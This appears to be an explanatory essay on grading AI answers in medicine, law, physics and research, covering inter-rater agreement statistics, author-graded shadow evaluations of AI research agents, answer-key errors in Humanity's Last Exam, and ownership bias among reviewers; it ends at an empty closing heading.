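# Who should grade AI answers in specialist domains, and what their disagreements reveal

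## What does it mean to grade an expert answer, and how is agreement measured?

Grading an AI answer means giving a score or verdict to an AI system's written answer to a question. The system is usually a large language model. Developers use these grades to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. When a question has one short correct answer, a computer can grade the response against an answer key. But in medicine, law, mathematics and research, many of the questions people care about need a page of free text, which a person or another model has to read and judge. Different readers give different grades, sometimes different enough to change which model scores higher.

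In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions that other American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. One question that shows the difficulty of grading asks which laboratory tests a patient needs every year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. The first answer includes thiamine, zinc and copper in the yearly panel, along with the usual vitamins and blood counts. The second reserves thiamine testing for patients with vomiting, poor intake, rapid weight loss or another risk factor, and recommends testing zinc and copper mainly after operations that reduce absorption. Both answers cite the same professional society and warn that the right panel depends on the procedure. The physicians judged which answer was better, a method called pairwise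 comparison, rather than giving each a mark out of ten. They did this blind, without knowing which system had written which answer.

A program could grade an answer by comparing its text with a reference answer, which graders take as correct. Traditional measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the two texts share. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiveMedBench* that these measures miss clinical correctness. They would give a high score to an answer that copied the reference almost word for word but wrongly told the patient to stop testing after two years, and a low score to a sound answer in different words.

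Matching can fail even when there is only one right answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P* with a fourth on top. The answer key had √6*P*/18 and the model wrote *P*/(3√6). These are equal, but the scorer, which counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, gave the model zero.

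A better matching program would fix the rope problem but not a flawed answer key, and keys written by experts are often flawed. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, Ansari and colleagues' auditors repaired 29 questions and threw one out. One model's score then rose from 61 to 87 percent with no change to the grading program. It is hard to see what a key for the bariatric question would look like, because whoever wrote it would have to decide in advance whether conditional thiamine testing counts as right, which is where the two answers differ.

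### Four kinds of grader

So somebody has to read the answer, and there are four candidates.

The originating author wrote the question or did the research that the AI was asked to answer or repeat. This person knows why the question arose and what would settle it, and may also have a favourite answer or a reputation tied to one. An independent specialist is a qualified expert in the field who wrote neither the question nor any of the answers. The specialist therefore has less to defend, but has only the written material to go on. A crowd rater has no training in the domain but can tell whether an answer is clear and seems to address the question. Their interest in the result is at most that of a paid worker or an ordinary user. A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores or ranks answers. It was trained on a great deal of text about the field and has no career to protect,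 but it may be grading its own output or that of a closely related model.

Feng and colleagues had 149 independent specialists, matched to questions by specialty, and three model graders grade the same pairs. They concede that a matched specialist still lacks the context in which the question came up, so a high score in their survey may not match the score the answer would earn during patient care. The originating author has that context.

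### Graders can agree and be wrong

Reliability is the extent to which graders give the same answer the same grade. Validity is the extent to which the grade tracks the real quality of the answer. Graders who contradict each other cannot all be right, so validity requires some reliability, but consistent grades can still be wrong. The physics scorer was perfectly reliable, since it would return zero on the rope problem every time, but that consistency does not show that zero was the correct grade.

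*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a grader that gives every answer the same verdict is perfectly consistent but measures nothing. The paper therefore tests whether model graders keep their verdicts when an edit leaves the relevant quality of an answer unchanged, and change them when an edit slightly alters that quality. Across seven model graders and four domains, the score was 0.945 on the first test and 0.319 on the second. A study that measured only consistency would have missed how poorly the graders responded to changes in quality.

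The same gap appears when people grade alongside models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three model graders and three senior law students to rate an AI's reasoning about free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights, with the Court's own reasoning in front of them. The model graders were consistent with one another but aligned only weakly with the students, so agreement among the models did not indicate what trained human readers would conclude. Because law students are not judges, the weak alignment does not by itself show which side was mistaken.

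In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether each AI reply acknowledged that something was missing. Four model graders from four companies judged the replies, and two independent clinicians judged a blinded sample of 50. All four models passed the same 31 of those 50 replies, but the stricter clinician failed eight of the 31 and the more lenient one failed five. Models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, in which case agreement from a fourth model adds little evidence to the first model's verdict. The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. They disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies, so there may be no single expert view against which to check a grader's validity.

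### Measuring agreement on 100 answers

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the verdicts coincide:

$$p_o = \frac{70 + 10}{100} = 0.80$$

That sounds good until one notices how often the graders pass things. If each passed 80 answers in 100 at random, without reading any of them, both would pass a given answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2. Chance agreement is then

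$$p_e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, asks how much of the room above chance the graders have filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. The drop from a raw agreement of 0.80 to a kappa of 0.375 is not unusual. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for each of 21 model graders.

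Macro-F1 approaches the matter differently. It takes one grader (or a panel's majority vote) as the reference and asks how well the other recovers each verdict separately. For a verdict *c*, let TP be the number of answers that both graders give *c*, FP the number that only the second grader gives *c*, and FN the number that only the reference does. Then

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{pass} + F1_{fail}\right)$$

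For passes this gives 140/160, or 0.875. For fails it gives 20/40, or 0.50. The average is about 0.69. The score for fails is more informative because it reflects that Grader B also failed only half of the 20 answers that Grader A failed. If the fails are dangerous medical advice, that disagreement matters much more than the agreement on 70 harmless answers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose macro-F1 for a similar reason in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their graders used rubrics, which list separate criteria that an answer either meets or does not, and "met" was the rarer verdict.

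A macro-F1 is hard to interpret without knowing what people score on the same task. Zhao and colleagues' model grader reached 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while the physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with a reference built from the other two. The references differ, so the scores are not quite comparable, but the model was at least in the physicians' range. Yan and colleagues' model grader reached 0.76, while two physicians reached 0.89 with each other. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model grader can match physicians overall and still share biases with the models it grades.

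### When nearly everything passes

Kappa has a well-known peculiarity, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Keep agreement at 80 percent and change only how many answers pass:

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | AC1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 + 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 + 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
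| 80 | 0 | 10 + 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

When the pass rate is very high, two graders passing answers at random at that rate would agree nearly all the time. This leaves little room for agreement above chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. If one grader passes everything, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero, no matter how rarely the other grader fails an answer.

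The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure, AC1, that is less sensitive to this. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average pass rate of the two graders. In the 100-answer example *q* is 0.8, the chance term is 0.32, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or 0.71. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, with Gwet among them, give a real instance from psychiatry. Two raters assessed eight patients for avoidant personality disorder and agreed on seven, all of them without the disorder. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.858. (With eight patients, neither number can bear much weight.)

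Wongpakaran and colleagues consider AC1 the better measure, but the bottom row of the table suggests caution. There the two graders never agree on which answer to fail, which should alarm anyone who needs bad answers caught. Kappa and macro-F1 are both low for that reason, yet the AC1 of 0.76 looks reassuring. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that "chance" is not observed in the data but follows from a model of how graders would behave if they were not really agreeing. Replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model. The sensible course is to publish the whole two-by-two table, so that readers can compute whichever measure they prefer.

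AC1 is also easy to misuse. Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they do not carry over to AC1. Yan and colleagues apply them to AC1 anyway. When their two physicians checked the benchmark's patient cases, one approved all of them and the other about 98 percent, for an AC1 of 0.979. Kappa for such a pair is zero. The high approval rates are a good sign about the cases, but they are almost no evidence of whether the two physicians would spot the same bad one.

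A skewed pass rate does not explain every low kappa. Afrasyab's two clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50, and he attributes the modest kappa partly to skew. A difference of 0.03 hardly supports that. The clinicians passed 52 and 70 percent of the replies, which is not very lopsided, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

In the bariatric study, Feng and colleagues report that physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74 to 77 percent of the time, but they count two ratings as agreeing if they fall within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Two people choosing points at random would agree by this measure 52 percent of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer is to verify. One physician's opinion on one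 pair of answers is therefore weak evidence. An average over 1,156 such comparisons can still reveal differences between the systems, because the physicians' individual quirks partly cancel out, though any bias they share does not.

### Why the choice of grader matters beyond benchmarks

A bad grade is a bad measurement, and it does more harm when developers train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward signal. People cannot read millions of answers, so the score often comes from a model grader or from a reward model, which developers train on past grades or preferences to predict the score a grader would give.

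The algorithm's only information about quality is that number. In Afrasyab's sample, the most lenient model grader passed 17 replies that the stricter clinician considered overconfident. On a benchmark, such passes inflate the safety score. In training, they would reward a model, about one time in three, for answering confidently when the clinician wanted it to notice that half the message was missing.

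Better graders are the obvious solution, but there may not be enough of them. Ansari and colleagues had a team of physics faculty and graduate researchers but audited only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest. Those challenges had definite final answers. The shortage is more severe for a long proof or a month of autonomous research, and at some point no available expert can check the work unaided. Methods for supervising AI work past that point are called scalable oversight. For example, a second model can look for errors that a person can then confirm, or a task can be split into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

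## What can the originating author judge that others cannot?

Experts who can follow a long piece of research are scarce, but every research question comes with at least one, the person who has already worked on it. A published paper mostly describes the approach that worked, but its author also remembers the ones that failed and how promising some of them looked at first. An AI that reports an encouraging early result from one of those failed approaches may well convince a reader who has never tried it.

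While the paper is unpublished, the author can also judge how much progress the AI makes on its own, because the AI cannot look up the findings and its training data cannot contain them.

This is a reason to let the originating author grade the answers. Authors can also write the question, and the reference answer or the criteria used in its place, but someone who does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Authors are least reliable at writing reference answers, which is also the work that other people check least.

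### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest trial of author grading so far. The researchers gave the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public to an AI agent, a model that can run code, browse the web and work for days on its own. The agent never saw the paper. The paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The usual alternative is blind peer review of AI-written papers, but its verdicts are partly random, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances.

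They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's "personas" (stable patterns in how it behaves) can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become materially less accurate on new data, without raising an alarm when the data has changed harmlessly. The authors wrote up both questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

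Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for computing hardware, and the open web. The researchers stepped in to fix a software bug, to extend the original deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did the rest themselves, including all of the engineering. The authors then filled in a standard review form:

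| | Personas paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The tabular agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, but wrote that in his own experience those signals do not work. He could therefore vouch for the negative results and still reject the conclusion. A reviewer without his experience would have had to trust the results or rerun the experiments.

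David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand. He also objected that its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then scored the trait by counting words typical of it. One result interested him. Training a model to adopt a misaligned style did not lead it to give badly misaligned answers, contrary to what researchers in the area would expect, and he knew of no public paper reporting this.

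Both authors recognised their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses, which nobody else could have done. The agents soon gave those ideas up. The tabular agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five hours. Because the authors had started from similar ideas and kept going, they were well placed to see how early the agents had given up.

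Africa also commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a formal review. No outside reviewer could have made that complaint. It is also unclear whether it should count against the agent, which had received only a question and had never seen the original paper. Here the author's special knowledge is hard to separate from a preference for his own approach.

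### What the AI reviewers noticed

Most of the objections in the two reviews could have come from someone other than the originating author. A careful specialist could have spotted the hand-picked traits, the overclaiming and the dense prose from the submitted papers alone, and language models did spot them.

The agents got AI feedback from outside reviewing tools and from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Across some fifteen rounds of revision, this copy never recommended acceptance. It mostly returned "Weak Reject", a less harsh verdict than either author's. The outside tools disagreed with each other. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the CMU Paper Reviewer and a commercial tool, refine.ink, were far less favourable. Both agents gave the Stanford verdict too much weight and cited it in their final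 reports.

The self-reviews raised criticisms similar to the authors' own. Africa wrote that the traits "appear hand-picked", and in its last self-review the agent also called them hand-picked and added that they made for the most favorable test possible. Nguyen objected to a "huge leap" from a few failed signals to a general claim. The self-review of that paper likewise argued that the failure of six hand-designed statistics could not rule out an advantage from looking inside the model.

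The authors and the models ranked these faults differently. The authors treated the reliance on hand-made or synthetic examples as one of the most damning problems. The AI reviews mentioned it among many smaller complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. An unranked list of twenty criticisms, even if all are correct, is little help to someone deciding whether a project is worth saving.

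The study cannot quite show that this sense of proportion comes from having written the original work, because no independent specialist graded the same two papers. Experience in the field might be enough. Kirgis and colleagues also cannot say how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. For the same reason, the two rejections are no evidence that the originating authors would have recognised a good paper that took a different approach from theirs.

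The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They also co-wrote the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews. They also repeated the tabular experiment with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures. The sample is small because each review takes days and needs an expert on that exact question.

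### Writing down what the author knows

When authors have little time, one option is to record their judgement once and let somebody else apply it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, does roughly this. It asks AI agents to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. Two research engineers drafted a rubric for each paper, colleagues revised it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it and confirmed that it was accurate. The team approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. Each rubric took tens of hours.

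A *PaperBench* rubric is a tree. At the top is a broad requirement, for example that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This divides into narrower requirements until each one is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes, such as whether the code converts a reward into one of 32 levels in the way the paper describes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Each scores 1 if met and 0 if not. Every requirement higher up gets the weighted average of those directly beneath it:

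$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a requirement with weight 3 is half met and its neighbour with weight 1 is fully met, the requirement above them scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 0.625. The weights reflect importance, so a tedious but minor step earns little. They also show which faults matter most, which the AI reviews of the shadow papers did not. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rubric involves choices, and that many other versions of each one would be just as valid.

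The authors also filled gaps in their own papers. Published methods often omit details needed to repeat the work, so each paper comes with an addendum in which its author clarifies points that an independent specialist would have had to guess.

Starace and colleagues used a model, rather than the papers' original authors, to grade replication attempts. They estimate that a human expert would need about 12 hours per attempt, or $1,200 at $100 an hour, while the model grader cost about $66. To test it, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the model's verdicts with their own on each requirement. The model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. A larger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830.

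They call their grader a reasonable stand-in for a human one, which may be right, but they treat human performance as perfect and so give no second expert's score to compare with the 0.83. That score also measures only whether the model applies the rubric as a person would, not whether the rubric is any good.

Authors' work can be an unreliable standard, because their code may not match what they say they did. Starace and colleagues did not expect the authors' published code to earn full marks, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs, and because it lacked a script that the benchmark requires.

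### When the answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, from mathematics to classics, that many developers use to compare their best models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists supplied questions, each with a short answer and an explanation. A model grader compares AI answers with the contributor's, so a mistake in the contributor's answer does the same harm as the faulty physics answer keys in CMT-Benchmark.

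In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used human experts and its own AI tools to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

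An answer that contradicts the literature may still be right. The exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a contributor who works on a topic may know that the published account is out of date. The organisers reported their own check in a revised version of Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Experts disagreed with the answer to 18 percent of questions in a health-focused subset, which is high for an answer key. The figure rose to 25 percent when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

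Specialists get so many of their own questions wrong partly because nobody had to check them thoroughly. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. For questions this hard, the contributor's word was often the only evidence that an answer was correct.

The selection procedure probably made matters worse. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models got "wrong" went forward to human review. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got through. But a question with a wrong answer key is very good at defeating models, because a model that solves it correctly still fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt was a different question and that contributors were wrong 5 percent of the time. That makes 3,500 faulty questions,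 and nearly all of them would pass. Their share of the questions that reached human reviewers would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 70{,}000}{13{,}000} \approx 0.27$$

So contributors who were right 95 times in 100 could still produce a pool in which more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. Prizes of up to $5,000 and an offer of co-authorship gave them a reason to keep trying questions until the models failed one. High error rates in the finished exam are therefore poor evidence that specialists are careless in general. They do show that test makers should not select questions because models fail them and then accept the author's answer without checking it.

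A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered every subject. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts at Alibaba then decided. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and revised another 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, in some cases because experts disagreed or because nobody available had the right knowledge.

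Some of the 1,143 revisions only repair the explanation, so the models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had faulty wording or a wrong answer. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14 to 52 percent, a gain of 38 points. Over the whole text-only exam it gained about 10 points. If that whole gain came from the changed questions, they must make up roughly 10/38 of the exam, or 26 percent. The same calculation for the other six models listed gives between 24 and 29 percent. These estimates are close to FutureHouse's figure, although they cover more subjects and include faults in the question as well as the answer.

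The jump in scores is weaker evidence that the new answers are right, because the experts had looked at model attempts. If they relied on those attempts when choosing a new answer, the answer key would have moved towards the answers models tend to produce, and scores would have risen whether or not the old answer was wrong. Some corrections are beyond dispute, though. In one physics question, the original solution confused three different energies and gave a negative value for a quantity that must be positive.

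### Three jobs for one person

These projects divide the work in quite different ways:

| | Question | Reference answer or criteria | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Author | None written, but the author has an unpublished paper | Author |
| *PaperBench* | Benchmark team: replicate this paper | Engineers, corrected by the author | Model grader |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Author | Author | Model grader |

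An author's mistake is easiest to see when the author gives the grade. Nguyen and Africa had to write out their reasons, so anyone who disagrees can read their reviews and dispute them. A mistake in a reference answer is harder to see, because models are marked "incorrect" without an explanation, and it does more damage, because it affects every model tested. But a reference answer is also the easiest of the three to check in advance. Another specialist can answer the question without seeing the key, and if the two answers differ, somebody can find out why before the question is used.

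Authors' judgment deserves the most trust on what a question means, but even there it has limits. One computer science question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target should accept if the same model is used for both roles. The contributor answered less than 100 percent of the time, because graphics chips do the arithmetic slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100 percent, arguing that the question was about the algorithm and that the contributor had confused theory with hardware.

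They are right in theory, but the contributor described the exercise as a sanity check, which engineers run on actual machines, where the original answer may well be correct. An AI that sees only the text cannot tell which was meant, so a sensible answer would be marked wrong under either key. It would be better to reword the question, and only the contributor knows what it was supposed to ask. The procedure that Zhai and colleagues describe has two teams of outside experts, several models and a final panel, but no step for asking the contributor.

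## How far does ownership bias a grade?

When asked what they meant, contributors may want to defend the answer they have already given. Ownership bias is a shift in a grade caused by the grader's stake in the question, the method or the answer. Someone who has spent a year on one approach may sincerely find it more natural than a rival, and grade accordingly.

### Five kinds of stake

Several different stakes could move an author's grade, and they do not all push the same way:

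| Stake | Effect on the grade | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring one's own method | Raises answers that use it, lowers others | Authors and non-authors grade two correct answers to one question, only one of which uses the author's method |
| Defending one's own reference answer | Raises answers that match it, lowers answers that contradict it | A random half of the graders write down their own answer before they see the AI's |
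| Wanting credit | Raises answers that cite the author, lowers answers that don't | Add or remove the citation at random and leave the rest alone |
| An interest in AI failing or succeeding | Down or up | Label identical answers "AI" or "human" at random, and check whether the label matters more to graders with more at stake |
| Knowing that an AI wrote the answer | Usually down, but up for graders whom AI impresses | The same random labels, averaged over all graders |

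Peer review offers models for some of these experiments. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 108 researchers that tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores. One group scored a flawed version of a paper and then saw a corrected version, while a control group saw only the corrected one. If the first group's revised scores stay below the control group's, their earlier judgement is still influencing their scores. The same design would suit testing an author whose reference answer turns out to be wrong. For testing the effect of labels, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes randomised trials that attribute an abstract either to a person or to an AI, with payments to encourage care.

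The effect of preferring one's own method is harder to predict than the table suggests. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a literature review, warns that a reviewer from a competing school of thought may see no value in a study. But authors can also welcome a method different from their own. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on unpublished mathematics and had each problem's contributor write a statement beforehand. Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, wrote in his that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

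Anyone can have a stake in how AI performs, but authors may feel it more strongly because the AI is attempting their own job. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes a good deal of "us vs them" feeling towards the AI companies at the workshop where she and other mathematicians prepared these problems. She also describes hard work to avoid conflicts of interest. Contributors had to promise not to work for an AI company while the project ran, which removed a financial stake but didn't remove that feeling.

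### Authors judging the judges

The best measurements come from scientific conferences, where authors regularly read judgements of their own work. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked papers' authors, their reviewers, the meta-reviewers who oversee the process, and outside experts to rate the quality of reviews at NeurIPS 2022 on a seven-point scale. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The other groups showed no strong trend.

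Because favourable reviews might also be better reviews, Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 matched pairs of ratings. In each pair, one author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews were similar in length, and their average ratings from non-authors were within a point of each other. Authors still rated the "accept" review 1.41 points higher on average and preferred it in 82 percent of pairs, counting a tie as half.

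The matching is fairly loose. If non-authors had rated every "accept" review a full point higher, ownership would account for only about 0.4 of the 1.41 points, though that is an extreme case. Authors also know their papers better than anyone, so they may notice that a hostile review rests on a misreading that non-authors missed. This knowledge should matter most for judging whether the reviewer understood the paper, and much less for judging whether the review covered the required topics. Yet the gap was 1.12 points for understanding and 0.97 for coverage, both on five-point scales. Authors' knowledge therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless those who spot a misreading mark the review down on everything.

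For comparison, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 458 outside experts rated either a real review or a version padded with useless text to nearly three times its length. Padding raised the rating by 0.56 points. So a favourable verdict raised authors' ratings about two and a half times as much as padding raised ratings by people with no stake, although the figure for authors comes from matching rather than randomisation.

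Wanting credit seems to have a smaller effect. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) compared reviewers of the same submission, some of whom had work in its bibliography. At a 2021 conference on economics and computation, the cited reviewers scored the submission 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale than the others did (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.40). A reviewer can be right to mark down a paper that ignores relevant work, so the study excluded submissions where a reviewer had a fair complaint of this kind. Of 110 reviews that flagged missing literature, only three validly complained that the reviewer's own work was missing. The 0.23 points are about 6 percent of the scale's range, while the authors' 1.41 points are about 24 percent of the range of their scale. The study is observational, so cited reviewers may be more lenient for some other reason.

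### Overrating one's own work

An author who overrates their own paper will presumably grade an AI too harshly when using that paper as the yardstick. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at NeurIPS 2021 to forecast each paper's chance of acceptance, and told them that the conference had recently accepted about 21 percent. The median forecast was 70 percent, but the conference accepted 25.8 percent. Forecasts above 35 percent bore no relation to the outcome. Experience did not help much. Authors senior enough to serve as meta-reviewers had a mean squared error of 0.33, whereas forecasting 25 percent for every paper would have given an error of about 0.19.

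A forecast of what a committee will do is not quite a grade. Most authors did not give a forecast, although about 70 percent of the papers had one from at least one author. The survey also suggests that ownership does not explain every disagreement. When co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about 32 percent of the pairs, even though they had a similar stake in the papers. Authors' rankings differed from the conference's decisions at almost the same rate, 34 percent. An author and an outside specialist may therefore disagree about an AI answer for the same reasons two co-authors would, and not because of ownership.

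How much harm a bias does depends on whether it affects every answer equally. Goldberg and colleagues model the score that evaluator *j* gives to review *i* as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where *f* is the quality of the review, *b* is how lenient the evaluator is, and *ε* is everything else. If one author grades two AI answers, *b* is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. A harsh author can still rank the models correctly. But a preference for one's own method depends on the answer as well as the grader. It adds a term that does not drop out, and it can put the worse answer first.

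### Checking facts

Ownership should matter less when the grader only has to look something up. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared judgments of whether 17 published rheumatology articles met STROBE, a 22-item checklist of what an observational study should report. The judgments came from checklists completed by the articles' own authors, from five human reviewers ranging from junior to senior, and from two models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Overall agreement was 85.0 percent, with an AC1 of 0.826.

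The models agreed perfectly with the authors and with every human reviewer on whether an article stated its objectives or summarised its key results. This is reassuring, but the test wasn't demanding, because the articles came from leading journals that require the checklist, and nearly all of them probably satisfied such basic items.

Larger gaps appeared on items that need some judgement. Authors and models had an AC1 of only 0.071 to 0.272 on whether an article properly reported its sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result survives different assumptions. The models agreed moderately with the senior reviewer, while the junior reviewers generally sided with the authors. Bilgin and colleagues infer that authors view their own methods more favourably and that junior reviewers tend to believe them. That may be right, but AC1 would be just as low if the authors had been too strict.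 An author also knows which analyses the team ran and may recognise one in a phrase that means little to an outsider. With 17 articles, a few such cases could account for the difference.

### A referee without a citation

Schwartz had proved that a Möbius band made of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the problem with a different kind of map so that an AI could not simply quote his theorem. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, so he did not get the surprise he had hoped for.

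One of the solutions reproduced Schwartz's arguments down to the labels T, B, D and H. It cited two older papers on the subject but not his. A referee wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited too. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that readers can deduce who this referee was. It was apparently Schwartz, grading answers to his own question.

The solution still passed, with a verdict of "minor revisions". The organisers had told referees not to grade a comprehensible and correct proof any lower than that, however bad its citations. Such a rule can stop a referee's grievance from causing a correct answer to fail, but it is unclear how this referee would have graded the solution without it.

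Graders often care about credit even when it is owed to somebody else, so the complaint was not just wounded pride. Another AI solution to the same problem borrowed Schwartz's terminology without credit, and both of its referees objected. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected it at once. All three referees of one solution to a logic problem asked for revisions because it failed to credit earlier work, including papers by the mathematician Turetsky.

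### The experiment nobody here has run

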